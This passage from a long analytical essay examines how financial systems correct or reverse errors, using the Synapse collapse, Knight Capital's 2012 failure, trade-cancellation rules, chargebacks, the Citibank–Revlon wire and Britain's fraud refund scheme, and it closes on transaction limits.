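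An internal report counted 10 "near misses" of at least $1 billion at Citigroup in 2024 and 13 in 2023, according to The Irish Times. In a near miss, a bank processes the wrong amount but gets the money back. US banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there are no comprehensive public figures on the errors that banks fully reverse. This makes the dependence claim hard to test.

### The Synapse collapse

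Citigroup had to correct only its own books. Synapse Financial Technologies kept the records that connected several banks with financial apps such as the savings app Yotta. Customers deposited money through an app, and the banks held it, often in pooled accounts. Synapse's ledger was supposed to track how much belonged to each customer and which bank had it.

Synapse's ledgers disagreed with the records of Evolve Bank & Trust, its first partner bank, long before Synapse failed. Mikula (2025), in *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*, cites a November 2022 e-mail about discrepancies of hundreds of millions of dollars between the ledgers and what Evolve believed it held. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) later sued Synapse. According to the CFPB's *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), Synapse and Evolve both knew by September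 2023 at the latest that Evolve was tens of millions of dollars short.

So the companies had found the discrepancy at least eight months before customers lost access to their money, and had not resolved it. From October 2023, Synapse made the records harder to match by moving many customers' funds from Evolve to other banks through a subsidiary. Evolve still received those customers' wages and handled their debit cards, while another bank, Lineage, sent their outgoing payments.

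In February 2024, Evolve's auditor asked Synapse to confirm the balances it held at the bank. Synapse's general counsel replied that Evolve's list included 113 accounts missing from the data the two companies exchanged daily and omitted 29 that it should have contained. Mikula found that Evolve nevertheless received clean audit opinions for every year from 2021 to 2024. Todd Baker, a banking specialist at Columbia University, told him that an accounting audit isn't designed to capture this kind of risk.

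Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. A buyer was willing to take over the business if Synapse and Evolve made up the deficit, but they couldn't agree on it. On 11 May Evolve lost access to Synapse's online dashboard, and it was no longer getting the daily ledger reports. Evolve and Lineage both froze all customer activity. Customers could not withdraw money, pay bills or receive their wages. Some told the CFPB that they could not afford food or rent.

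The court appointed Jelena McWilliams, a former head of the US deposit insurance agency, as bankruptcy trustee. Her law firm, Cravath (2025), reported in January 2025 that the banks had returned more than $192 million of the $219 million they said they held for customers. Customers who were still missing money had often lost most of their savings. NBC Connecticut reported that 13,725 Yotta customers had deposited $64.9 million and were being offered $11.8 million in total, or 18 cents on the dollar.

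No one has established how much is missing. Early court filings put the amount owed to customers at about $265 million, $46 million more than the banks held. McWilliams usually estimated the shortfall at $65 million to $95 million, and the CFPB, citing her work, gave a range of $60 million to $90 million. FINRA found a gap of about $92 million, apparently at Evolve alone. PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy Trustee Seeks Chapter 7 or Dismissal* notes that McWilliams had no budget to investigate the cause or the exact amount. The record was unreliable and Synapse no longer had the means to repair it, so two conditions for reversal had failed together.

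The banks have blamed Synapse and one another in court. In autumn 2025 the judge dismissed the bankruptcy case and allowed McWilliams to destroy the remaining records for privacy reasons, according to American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims*. She had already given out copies of the main ledger database and some reconciliation files.

Compensation is now more likely to come from the government. The CFPB fined Synapse $1, which allowed the agency to compensate victims from a fund that pools penalties from all its cases. Its *Civil Penalty Fund* page lists $46,248,291 set aside for Synapse's victims on 28 November 2025. The agency has not explained the figure, which nearly equals the gap reported in the early court filings. If McWilliams's range is right, the money would cover between half and 70 per cent of the shortfall.

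The CFPB had not begun to take claims as of May 2026, according to the California financial regulator's *Notice to California Yotta Technologies Inc. Customers* (DFPI, 2026). Mikula found that in earlier cases the CFPB took an average of 682 days from final judgment to first payment. At that pace, Synapse's victims would wait until July 2027, more than three years after the freeze. Customers are also trying to recover money from an Arkansas bank through a proposed class action in Colorado, which was still pending in May, according to *Consumers Say Bank Can't Escape Fintech Collapse Suit* (Konieczny, 2026).

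Better bookkeeping would have shown Synapse and Evolve in 2022 how much money was missing and from whose accounts, perhaps while whoever had it could still return it. Accounting can expose an error and supply the evidence for correcting it, but it cannot itself return the money, and Synapse's customers still need someone to pay them.

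## Cancelling trades

A stock exchange can go beyond correcting the books and void a trade made at an absurd price, so that the buyer owes no money and the seller owes no shares. This legal cancellation is the closest thing in share trading to the undoing that Lampson described. US rules allow it only in narrow circumstances, and most of the trades in Knight Capital's 2012 software failure did not qualify.

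### Clearly erroneous trades

In US markets, a trade is "clearly erroneous" when its price is too far from the price just before it. Each exchange has a rule for its own trades, and FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities* covers trades that dealers make off-exchange. The rules are nearly identical and took their present form after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when regulators wanted to give officials less discretion over which trades to cancel.

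On Nasdaq, only member firms can request a review, so an investor has to go through a broker. Nasdaq must receive the request within 30 minutes of the trade, according to its filing in the Federal Register (2009). If the price was more than three times the permitted distance away, Nasdaq officials may accept a request up to 60 minutes after the trade. They can also act without a request. FINRA's officers usually act without one, generally within 30 minutes of learning of a trade and no later than the start of the next trading day.

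The official compares the trade with a reference price, normally the last sale on any US market before it. The trade is clearly erroneous if the difference reaches a set percentage:

| Reference price or event | Regular hours (9.30 a.m. to 4 p.m.) | Other hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
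| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a share last sold at $40, and at 7 a.m. a broker's faulty program buys 100 shares at $44. The difference is exactly the 10 per cent threshold, so the exchange can cancel the trade. If it does, the broker loses nothing. At $43.99 the difference is 9.975 per cent, so the trade stands and the broker has overpaid by $399, even though the error was smaller. In small cases like this one, an official may also consider other facts, such as news about the company or a system failure.

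Suppose the same program buys 20 different stocks within five minutes. The threshold rises to 30 per cent, so the exchange could cancel the purchase only if the price were $52 or more, and the purchase at $44 stands. The rules therefore undo a smaller part of a large error than of a small one. FINRA's reason is that a large event may affect so many trades that market participants need to know immediately which will stand.

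A party harmed by a cancellation can usually appeal. It can't appeal a ruling that FINRA made jointly with an exchange, and FINRA coordinates with the exchanges in the largest events. FINRA can also cancel several days of trades if all of them were based on the same badly mistaken information about a security, but it can't cancel trades that have reached their settlement date. Trades settle on the next business day, so FINRA has little time to act.

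During regular hours, most trades are no longer open to review. Since 2013, a system called Limit Up-Limit Down has kept trades inside a price band that moves with each share's recent price. In the Federal Register (2022), Nasdaq argued that this system could be better protection than review because it "prevents potentially erroneous trades from being executed in the first instance". Traders had also asked for certainty that a trade inside the bands would stand. Nasdaq kept reviews for a few cases, mainly securities without bands, system failures, and bands calculated from a wrong price.

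One of Nasdaq's examples shows how a band can be wrong. A company merges every ten of its shares into one, so if the old shares closed at $5, each new share should be worth $50. But trading opens at $5, and the system sets the bands at $4.50 and $5.50. Every mistaken trade falls inside them, so Nasdaq would use $50 as the reference price instead and cancel the trades.

The 2022 change is evidence against the dependence claim. The exchanges already had a working method for undoing bad trades, but for their busiest hours they largely replaced it with a method that blocks bad trades.

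### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges and other venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

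In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to begin on 1 August. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and no second technician checked the work. On the missed server, the flag still started Power Peg.

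From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error message "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9.30.

Seven servers then processed the new orders correctly. The eighth kept buying and selling after filling each order because the counter no longer stopped it. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They also removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

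In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions, trading 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It ended up holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in the other 74. Knight lost more than $460 million on these positions.

The exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30 per cent. Knight's loss was about 7 per cent of the $6.65 billion in positions, which suggests that most of its trades were at prices well within the 30 per cent limit. More of them would probably have qualified for cancellation under the lower thresholds for single stocks. The SEC found that the price moved by more than 10 per cent in 37 stocks in which Knight did over half the trading.

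The SEC could have pressed for wider cancellation but refused. Its chair, Mary Schapiro, explained why at an industry meeting later that year. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she saw no good reason to spread the losses from Knight's technology mistakes across the market. "They needed to be able to bear those costs themselves," she said. CMS's *SEC* (2012) reproduces a statement she made days after the failure, in which she said that clear rules on which trades the exchanges could cancel had helped to limit the event's impact.

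Making a firm pay should also give it a reason to test its software, and Schapiro said other firms had begun to ask what would happen to them in Knight's position. But Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million to such a mistake in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

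Within days of the August failure, a group of financial firms led by Jefferies rescued Knight with $400 million, in return for securities convertible into most of the company. These investors got their stake at a low price, and nobody compensated the existing shareholders, who lost 70 per cent of their equity. In July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO. That October Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its rule on brokers' access to the markets.

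Knight fits the dependence claim poorly. The exchanges cancelled very little of the erroneous trading, and the firm recovered almost none of its loss. Yet the market kept working, and the owners of that one company bore most of the cost. Some other investors also gained or lost by trading at distorted prices that morning, and most of those trades stood too.

The damage stayed limited because Knight stopped the router after 45 minutes and the loss was small enough for new investors to cover. Neither was certain. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, so another hour at that rate would have added about $600 million, and the investors might have refused to cover the loss.

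A defender of the dependence claim could answer that Knight's trading partners were safe because Knight paid them, and that money is easy to replace. That is true, but it attributes finance's resilience to firms that can absorb a loss, rather than to anyone's ability to reverse the error or repay the victim. One failure isn't enough to show how often each explanation applies, but it does show that a market can survive a large software error that nobody undoes.

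### Who pays for a cancellation

Schapiro's objection to spreading Knight's losses applies to cancellation in general, because cancelling a trade moves the loss to whoever relied on it.

The faulty program bought 100 shares at $44 each when they were worth $40. Suppose the seller was a dealer that owned no shares and bought 100 from an investor at $43 to deliver. If both trades stand, the broker has overpaid by $400, of which $100 goes to the dealer and $300 to the investor.

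If the exchange cancels the broker's purchase, the broker gets its $400 back. The dealer's purchase at $43 is inside the threshold, so it stands. The dealer now owns 100 shares that cost it $4,300 and are worth $4,000, a loss of $300 caused by a mistake in somebody else's software. The broker would record a recovery rate of 100 per cent, but $300 of the $400 it recovered came from the dealer.

Korean investors faced this problem on a large scale on 5 August 2024. Many trade American shares during the Korean day, when it is night in New York, and their brokers sent these orders to Blue Ocean, a private US trading venue. Share prices were falling around the world that day. Blue Ocean's system failed under the volume of orders, and the venue cancelled trades that customers believed were complete.

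South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service counted about 90,000 affected accounts and 630 billion won (roughly $460 million) of cancelled trades. The losses were smaller than the value of the trades. Customers who had sold to escape the fall still owned the shares, and those who had bought near the bottom lost the gain. The brokers had to correct their customers' accounts, and some customers could not trade when the New York market opened that evening. Cancelling the trades passed part of the cost of the venue's software failure to investors who had made no error.

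The London Metal Exchange (LME) went further and cancelled trades that involved no software fault. On 8 March 2022 the price of nickel more than doubled in a few hours, to over $100,000 a tonne. Companies that had sold nickel in advance, notably the Chinese producer Tsingshan, faced enormous losses. The LME suspended trading and cancelled every nickel trade made since midnight, worth about $12 billion.

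The LME argued that the market had become disorderly. At those prices, its clearing house would have had to demand almost $20 billion in extra collateral from member firms, and the LME expected several of them to default. But cancelling the trades wiped out the profits of traders who had sold at the high prices. The hedge fund Elliott sued for $456 million and the trading firm Jane Street for about $15 million.

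The High Court in London dismissed both claims in November 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Elliott's appeal in October 2024. The judges decided only whether the LME had acted lawfully, not whether the right people had paid. In March 2025 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined the LME £9.2 million for weak controls during the price surge.

The SEC and the LME faced similar choices and decided them in opposite ways. Knight's loss threatened Knight itself, so the SEC could let the firm bear it. The LME feared a chain of defaults among the firms that supported its clearing house, so it cancelled trades and made the traders who had profited bear the cost of preventing those defaults. If its forecast was right, cancellation protected an institution that everyone in the market needed. But cancellation also made every later trade on the exchange a little less certain to stand, and nickel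 trading there fell sharply in the following months.

### Overnight price bands

Night trading in American shares is about to move onto the main exchanges. Mint's *Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, and more* lists five that plan to open overnight sessions on 6 December 2026. The sessions will run from 9 p.m. to about 4 a.m. New York time, when few people trade, so a single mistaken order can move a price far. The daytime price bands do not operate then.

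The exchanges therefore proposed separate bands in a Federal Register notice of 4 June 2026. The SEC approved the proposal on 5 August in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). Each evening, the exchange that lists a share will take two prices, the official closing price from regular trading and the price of the last standard-sized sale as of 7.45 p.m. The lower band will be 20 per cent below the lower price, and the upper band will be 20 per cent above the higher one. Trading venues must have procedures to prevent trades outside the bands.

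If a share closes at $40 and rises to $42 on evening news, it can trade overnight between $32 and $50.40. Using both prices lets the bands reflect news released after the close. The bands are much wider in percentage terms for cheap shares, because each must be at least $3 from its reference price if the share closed at $1 or more. A $5 share can therefore trade between $2 and $8.

Under the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2026), Nasdaq will add its own filters. At night, it will accept only limit orders, which state the worst price the customer will take. It will also reject a buy order priced above the lowest current offer, or a sell order priced below the highest current bid, by more than 10 per cent or 50 cents, whichever is greater.

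Trades in the night session can also be cancelled. Nasdaq's filing in the Federal Register (2026) extends its clearly erroneous rule to those hours and assigns a dedicated team to handle requests. Price bands and cancellation overlap more at night than in the daytime. Suppose a share closed and last sold at $40, but the lowest offer in a quiet market is $45. A purchase at $45 is allowed because it is inside the bands, which run from $32 to $48. But it is 12.5 per cent above the last sale, which exceeds the 10 per cent threshold for cancellation at night, so Nasdaq could cancel it afterwards.

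Rejecting an order has an advantage over cancelling a trade because nobody has yet relied on the order. But a band rejects any order outside it, whether the price is a mistake or reflects a real change in value. In the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the exchanges acknowledged that the bands might keep a share from reaching its proper price, but expected this to materially affect only a minority of stocks. The bands end at 4 a.m. because companies often publish important news in the early morning. If orders keep arriving outside the bands, the listing exchange can halt trading in the share for the rest of the night. The exchanges intend to replace this system with one closer to the daytime bands, possibly including limits that move with the price.

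Both sets of bands limit the price of a trade but not its size. Knight's router caused trouble by buying and selling millions of times, mostly at prices fairly close to the market's. Bands set at 20 per cent would have let most of those orders through.

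## Chargebacks, payment recalls and final settlement

Exchanges seldom cancel trades, but reversing card payments is routine. Visa handled 106 million disputes in 2025, 35 per cent more than in 2019 (Visa, 2026). It processed 281.3 billion transactions in the year to September 2026, according to Chargeflow, a company that sells dispute software. That suggests roughly one dispute for every 2,650 payments, though the two periods only partly overlap. But once a large payment between banks settles, the sender can't take it back and has to ask for the money or sue.

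### How a card dispute proceeds

Suppose a fault in a shop's payment software drops the decimal point from $60.00, and a customer pays $6,000 for a pair of shoes. If the customer used a credit card, the dispute falls under Regulation Z, which implements the US Truth in Lending Act. The customer has 60 days to dispute the charge, starting when the bank sends the first statement showing the error, according to a guide by the card-technology company Marqeta. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the bank must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles or 90 days, whichever is sooner.

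In the meantime, the customer can withhold the disputed amount. The law firm Akerman notes that the bank can't report the customer as a bad payer over that sum or close the account because of the dispute. The bank can skip the investigation and give the customer the money. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, doing so creates no presumption that an error occurred.

A debit card customer is worse off at first, because the $6,000 has already left the account. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, therefore makes the bank act faster, on a timetable set out in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (Benton, 2025). The customer again has 60 days from the statement and can start the process by phone. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 calendar days, or 90 for a purchase at a till,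 but generally only if it first credits the customer with the disputed amount and lets them spend it. If the customer denies authorising the payment, the bank has to prove otherwise. Once it finds an error, it has one business day to correct it.

Banks don't always comply. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Under Regulation E* reports that examiners have found banks that took more than 10 business days to investigate and gave the provisional credit late or not at all.

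Regulation E's definition of an error includes a bank's own computational and bookkeeping mistakes, so it covers software defects directly. But the error-resolution procedure applies only when a customer complains. Dispute counts therefore miss mistakes that the bank finds and corrects itself, which include some of the errors that are easiest to reverse.

The shoe shop will probably concede once it sees its own receipt. A dispute over a sofa that the customer says never arrived can take much longer. According to the OCC, the seller can answer the chargeback by presenting the charge again through its acquiring bank, with evidence such as a signed delivery note. If the evidence does not support the charge, the issuing bank can charge it back a second time. The acquiring bank can't present it again after that, but it can ask the card network to arbitrate. A shop that fails to produce a requested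 receipt in time loses the dispute even if the charge was valid.

Visa's chargeback process can be slow. Elavon's *Visa transactions Chargeback reason codes*, a guide from a firm that processes card payments for merchants, lists the deadlines for disputes over counterfeit-card fraud. The issuing bank has 120 days from the sale to open a dispute. Elavon then has 30 days to contest it, the issuing bank has 30 days to respond, and Elavon has 10 more to take the case to arbitration. Arbitration might therefore begin 190 days after the sale.

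The acquiring bank has to pay if the merchant becomes insolvent, and the bill can be large. Suppose a furniture shop takes $300,000 a month in card orders and delivers four months later. If it closes, customers could dispute $1.2 million of undelivered orders. An acquiring bank that earns half a per cent of the shop's sales makes $1,500 a month, so it would need 800 months of that income to cover the loss. Acquiring banks therefore investigate merchants before accepting them and may ask for collateral. The customer's right to a refund depends on these precautions and, if they fail, on the acquiring bank's capital.

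### Six payment channels

Card customers have unusually strong rights. The table compares the main ways to pay in the United States. The automated clearing house (ACH) is a network that processes wages, bills and other routine payments in batches, under rules written by the industry association Nacha. A wire is a single, often large transfer, and Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code governs when a sender can cancel it.

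| Channel | Time for reversal | Permitted grounds | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 60 days from the statement by law, often longer under network rules | Unauthorised use, wrong amount, undelivered goods, processing errors | None to begin; the merchant can contest it and the network can arbitrate |
| ACH | 5 banking days for a sender's mistake; about 60 days for an unauthorised debit from a consumer | Duplicate payment, wrong amount, wrong account, wrong date, or no authorisation | None from the account holder |
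| Wire | Until the receiving bank accepts it, often within seconds | Any before acceptance; afterwards mainly an unauthorised or duplicate payment, wrong recipient or excess amount | The receiving bank's after acceptance |
| Instant payment | None once sent | The sender's bank can request a return for error or fraud | The receiving bank's, and usually the recipient's |
| Cash | None once handed over | Only what the recipient or a court accepts | The recipient's, or a court order |
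| Cryptocurrency | None once the network has confirmed it | Only what the recipient or a court accepts | The recipient's, or a court order |

A right to reverse a payment doesn't guarantee that there is money left to recover. An ACH reversal is a new debit from the recipient's account, so it can fail if the recipient has already withdrawn the money.

A customer may also have a right to repayment when nobody can reverse the payment. Regulation E applies to instant payments, so if a thief sends one from a customer's account, the bank generally has to cover the loss even though it can't recall the transfer. The protection is much weaker if the thief persuades the customer to send the money, because the customer has then authorised the payment.

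### Why banks choose finality

Customers want time to dispute a charge, but banks want large incoming payments to be final so they can safely pass the money on. Suppose Bank A pays Bank B $10 million at 10 a.m., B uses it to pay C at 11, and C uses it to pay D at noon. If A could revoke its payment at 3 p.m., B would have to find $10 million elsewhere or revoke its payment to C, and C would face the same choice with D. Banks would therefore hold incoming money until the sender could no longer revoke it, which would slow payments down. Gray's databases treat committed transactions as permanent for much the same reason.

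Bankruptcy law used to create this risk in some countries. Under "zero-hour" rules, a court that declared a bank insolvent in the afternoon could cancel every payment the bank had made since midnight. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects payments in the systems it covers from such rules.

The best-known settlement failure involved Bankhaus Herstatt, a German bank that traded heavily in currencies. On 26 June 1974 regulators closed it at the end of the German business day, when it was still morning in New York. Other banks had already paid Herstatt in Deutschmarks and expected dollars later that day. Herstatt's bank in New York then stopped the dollar payments. The other banks could not take back their marks and had to file claims in Herstatt's insolvency.

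Those banks lost money because their payments in marks were irrevocable. Making the payments revocable would have helped them, but might have shifted the loss to anyone Herstatt had paid with the marks. Banks eventually found a better solution by making both halves of a currency trade final at the same moment. CLS, a specialised institution that opened in 2002, applies Gray's idea of an atomic transaction to two currencies by settling both payments or neither.

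Central banks and securities regulators adopted an international standard on finality in 2012. Principle 8 of their *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures* requires payment and settlement systems to provide final settlement by the end of the day a payment is due, and sooner where necessary. Each system must also define the point after which a participant can no longer revoke an instruction.

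The dependence claim fits poorly with large transfers between banks. Banks rely on these transfers because the sender cannot undo them, so most protection against a mistaken transfer has to come before settlement.

### Citibank and Revlon's lenders

Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest but wired them more than $900 million, the full amount Revlon owed, according to S&P Global (2021).

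To pay the interest, staff had to enter a repayment of the whole loan in Citibank's software and divert the principal to an internal account. The diversion required entries in three fields, but staff filled in only one, a human error that the software made easy. Citibank used a "six-eye" process, in which three people check a transfer, and all three missed the mistake.

Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but a group of fund managers refused to return more than $500 million, as the law firm Choate (2022) recounts. The wires were final, so Citibank could not recall them. It sued the managers instead, relying on the general rule that people must return money they receive by mistake.

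The managers invoked an exception called discharge for value, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt. Loeb & Loeb (2022) list the four elements that the trial judge considered:

- The lenders were Revlon's creditors on the day of the payment.
- Each received exactly the amount it was owed.
- Neither the lenders nor their managers had obtained the payment by misrepresentation.
- They were not on notice of Citibank's mistake.

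The last element decided the case. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2021) considered whether the lenders had constructive notice when the money arrived, meaning they should have realised the payment was a mistake even if they did not. It found that they had believed in good faith that Revlon was repaying its loan early, and let them keep the money.

An appeals court overturned the ruling on 8 September 2022. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) gives the court's two independent reasons. First, there were clear warning signs. So many people thought Revlon was insolvent that its debt traded at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, which made early repayment in full hard to believe. Second, the exception protects only creditors whose debt is already due, and Revlon's loan was not due until 2023. The loan in the leading New York precedent,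 discussed in the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), had been due and payable. According to Hill's *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight* (2022), the judges called the lenders' gain a "huge windfall".

Citibank recovered about 43 per cent of the money through voluntary returns and had to litigate for two years to establish its right to the rest. It was lucky that the recipients were professional investors with known addresses and enough money to pay. Even so, two courts reached opposite results on the same payment, so the bank couldn't have known in advance how much it would recover.

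Such mistakes are unusual, but Dickinson Law counts five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014, each for hundreds of millions of dollars. Financial Advisor's *Citi Loses Bid To Recoup Massive Mistake In Surprise Ruling* reports that the judge in the 2021 ruling suggested banks could take other "relatively costless steps" to make recovery more likely. Many loan contracts now require lenders to return mistaken payments, which gives the bank a stronger claim but doesn't make the wire itself revocable.

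### Refunds for British fraud victims

A thief is much less likely than a lender to keep the money where a court can reach it. In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, the thief tricks the victim into sending money, for example by posing as a bank or selling goods that don't exist. In Britain most of these payments go through Faster Payments, which transfers money almost immediately. Mondaq's *APP Fraud* explains that a bank may be able to stop or recover a payment if the victim notices quickly, but that thieves usually split the money and move it on at once, often abroad.

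Since 7 October 2024, payment firms in Britain have had to refund most individuals, very small businesses and charities that fall for these frauds. The victim's bank may make a deduction from the refund. It normally pays within five business days and collects half of what it pays from the firm that received the payment.

The refund is capped at £85,000 per claim. Regulators originally planned a cap of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The bank can deduct up to £100, and it can refuse a customer who was not careful enough, but neither rule applies to customers whose vulnerability made it harder for them to protect themselves. Payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges do not qualify.

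Britain's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR, 2026) reports that victims received £316 million, or 88 per cent of the money in reimbursable claims, between October 2024 and March 2026. Firms closed 82 per cent of claims within five business days. They rejected only 3 per cent because the customer had not taken enough care.

Little of this money came back from the thieves. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned, found that victims' banks recovered only 16 per cent of the value of reimbursable claims. The evaluation covers a shorter period than the PSR's figures, but together they imply that of every £100 lost, victims got back about £88 and banks recovered about £16. If the recovered money went towards refunds, payment firms covered the remaining £72. Victims and payment firms together therefore recovered only about 16 per cent of the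 money lost.

Making firms pay also gave them a reason to prevent fraud. Before the scheme, the firm that received a stolen payment usually paid nothing. Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud then cut those rates by 52 to 94 per cent. Firms with unusually bad figures might have improved anyway, but one told the researchers that the new rules were the main reason it had invested in better controls. Overall, the monthly value of APP fraud was about 21 per cent lower in the scheme's first year than in 2023, equivalent to £73 million a year. The rules applied to every firm at once, so the researchers had no comparison group and could not measure how much of the fall the scheme had caused.

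More recent figures are less encouraging. APP losses rose 22 per cent to £316 million in the first half of 2026, and victims got back 65 per cent of the money, according to a report by the banks' trade body, UK Finance, which The Paypers' *UK Finance* summarises. The trade body argues that refunds are not stopping fraud and that technology and telecoms companies must do more.

The figures aren't directly comparable. UK Finance includes more types of payment, and it dates a fraud by when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier Economics dates it by when the payment was made. The difference in dating matters most for investment fraud, which victims can take many months to recognise. But losses from purchase scams, which victims usually discover sooner, also rose 24 per cent, so the improvement in the first year may not have lasted.

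Thieves have also moved to payments that the scheme does not cover. Losses from international APP fraud rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Frontier Economics put the scheme's quantified net benefit at £17 million to £29 million a year. That range becomes a loss of £4 million to a gain of £8 million if the scheme caused all of the increase in international losses and if frauds not yet reported fell as much as the others. The true effect could be better, because APP fraud might have grown without the scheme.

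Seers reported for Reuters that no other country required such refunds as of June 2026. The PSR planned to consult on changes in December, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026).

### The cost of allowing disputes

The best-known case against reversible payments is in *Bitcoin: A Peer-to-Peer Electronic Cash System* (2008), in which the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto proposed Bitcoin. Nakamoto argued that banks cannot offer completely irreversible payments because they cannot avoid mediating disputes. Mediation costs money, which makes very small payments uneconomic. Sellers who fear reversals also ask customers for more information than they would otherwise need, and accept some fraud as unavoidable. Cash avoids these problems in person, but Nakamoto wrote that no online payment worked like cash without a trusted intermediary,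 even for a service that can't be taken back, such as a video lesson.

The direct cost of mediation matters mainly for tiny payments. If handling a dispute costs the parties a total of $25 and one in every 2,650 payments is disputed, the average cost is about one cent per payment. That is negligible for a $60 pair of shoes but almost a tenth of a 10-cent payment. This calculation leaves out the cost of sellers' precautions and of the goods they lose.

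Some of those losses come from dishonest customers. A customer can receive a jacket, tell the bank it never arrived, and keep both the jacket and the refund.

No one knows how common false claims are, because successful ones are recorded as genuine. The available figures measure different things. False claims accounted for 4.5 per cent of the money lost to fraud in a survey described in PYMNTS's *False Claims Take a Bigger Share of Fraud Dollars* (2026), about double their share a year earlier. In the British refund scheme, Frontier Economics found that firms rejected 0.5 per cent of claims by value because the customer had invented the fraud. Some firms suspected more false claims than they could prove, so the true share is probably higher.

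A bank can lose money on a false dispute even if it detects the fraud. Regulation E lets a customer spend the provisional credit while the bank investigates, which protects honest customers from waiting 45 or 90 days for their own money. But a dishonest customer can withdraw the credit and abandon the account, and the bank may then be unable to recover the money even after rejecting the claim.

Nakamoto proposed making payments irreversible to protect sellers and using escrow to protect buyers. Escrow holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. But if the buyer and seller disagree about whether the goods arrived, someone has to decide who gets the money, which brings back the mediation Nakamoto wanted to avoid.

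## Transaction limits

A transaction limit caps the size, number or total exposure of transactions, and software enforces it before they execute. A bank can use limits to restrict how much money leaves by wire or bitcoin, since it can't recall a settled wire or a confirmed bitcoin payment. Undoing an error raises the recovery rate *r*, while a limit reduces the gross loss, so a limit still helps when *r* is zero.

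Suppose a thief gets into Ann's $8,000 account at the payment app and tries to send himself all the money by irrevocable instant payment. If the app lets her send at most $500 a day and she notices the next morning, she loses $500, or $1,000 if the thief tried again just after midnight. She keeps the other $7,000 or more even if nobody ever finds him.

US regulators don't accept a quick cancellation as a substitute for a limit. Some brokers asked whether they could send an oversized order to an exchange and immediately send a cancellation. SEC staff answered no in *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), partly because the order might execute first.

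### Kinds of limit

| Control | Example | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Per-transaction cap | Reject any payment over $5,000 | Many smaller payments |
| Daily limit | Reject payments once the day's total reaches $10,000 | $10,000 a day until someone notices |
| Velocity limit | Reject more than five payments an hour | A few large payments |
| Credit or capital threshold | Reject orders that would take a customer's exposure, or the firm's own, above $30 million | Anything below the threshold |
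| Price collar | Reject orders priced more than 10 per cent from the market | Any number of orders near the market price |
| Holding period | Delay the first payment to a new recipient by 24 hours | An error that nobody notices within a day |
| Second approval | Require a colleague's consent above $50,000 | A mistake that both people miss |
| Kill switch | Cancel every order that has not yet executed | Whatever has already executed |

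The first five controls work even if nobody has noticed the error. A holding period only gives people time to notice it, and a kill switch is useless until they do. Second approval depends on the approver's attention, and the three people who checked Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders missed the error.

### The arithmetic

If an error repeats until somebody stops it, then

maximum loss ≈ permitted rate of loss × detection time, up to the aggregate cap.

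Detection time here includes the time it takes to stop the error. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives the example of a trading program that malfunctions and sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, for a total of $6 million a second. If the broker takes two minutes to detect the error, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

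With an added aggregate cap of $30 million, the program would reach the cap after five seconds, and the software would reject every later order. Without the cap, the broker's staff would have to notice the fault and stop the program within five seconds to achieve the same result.

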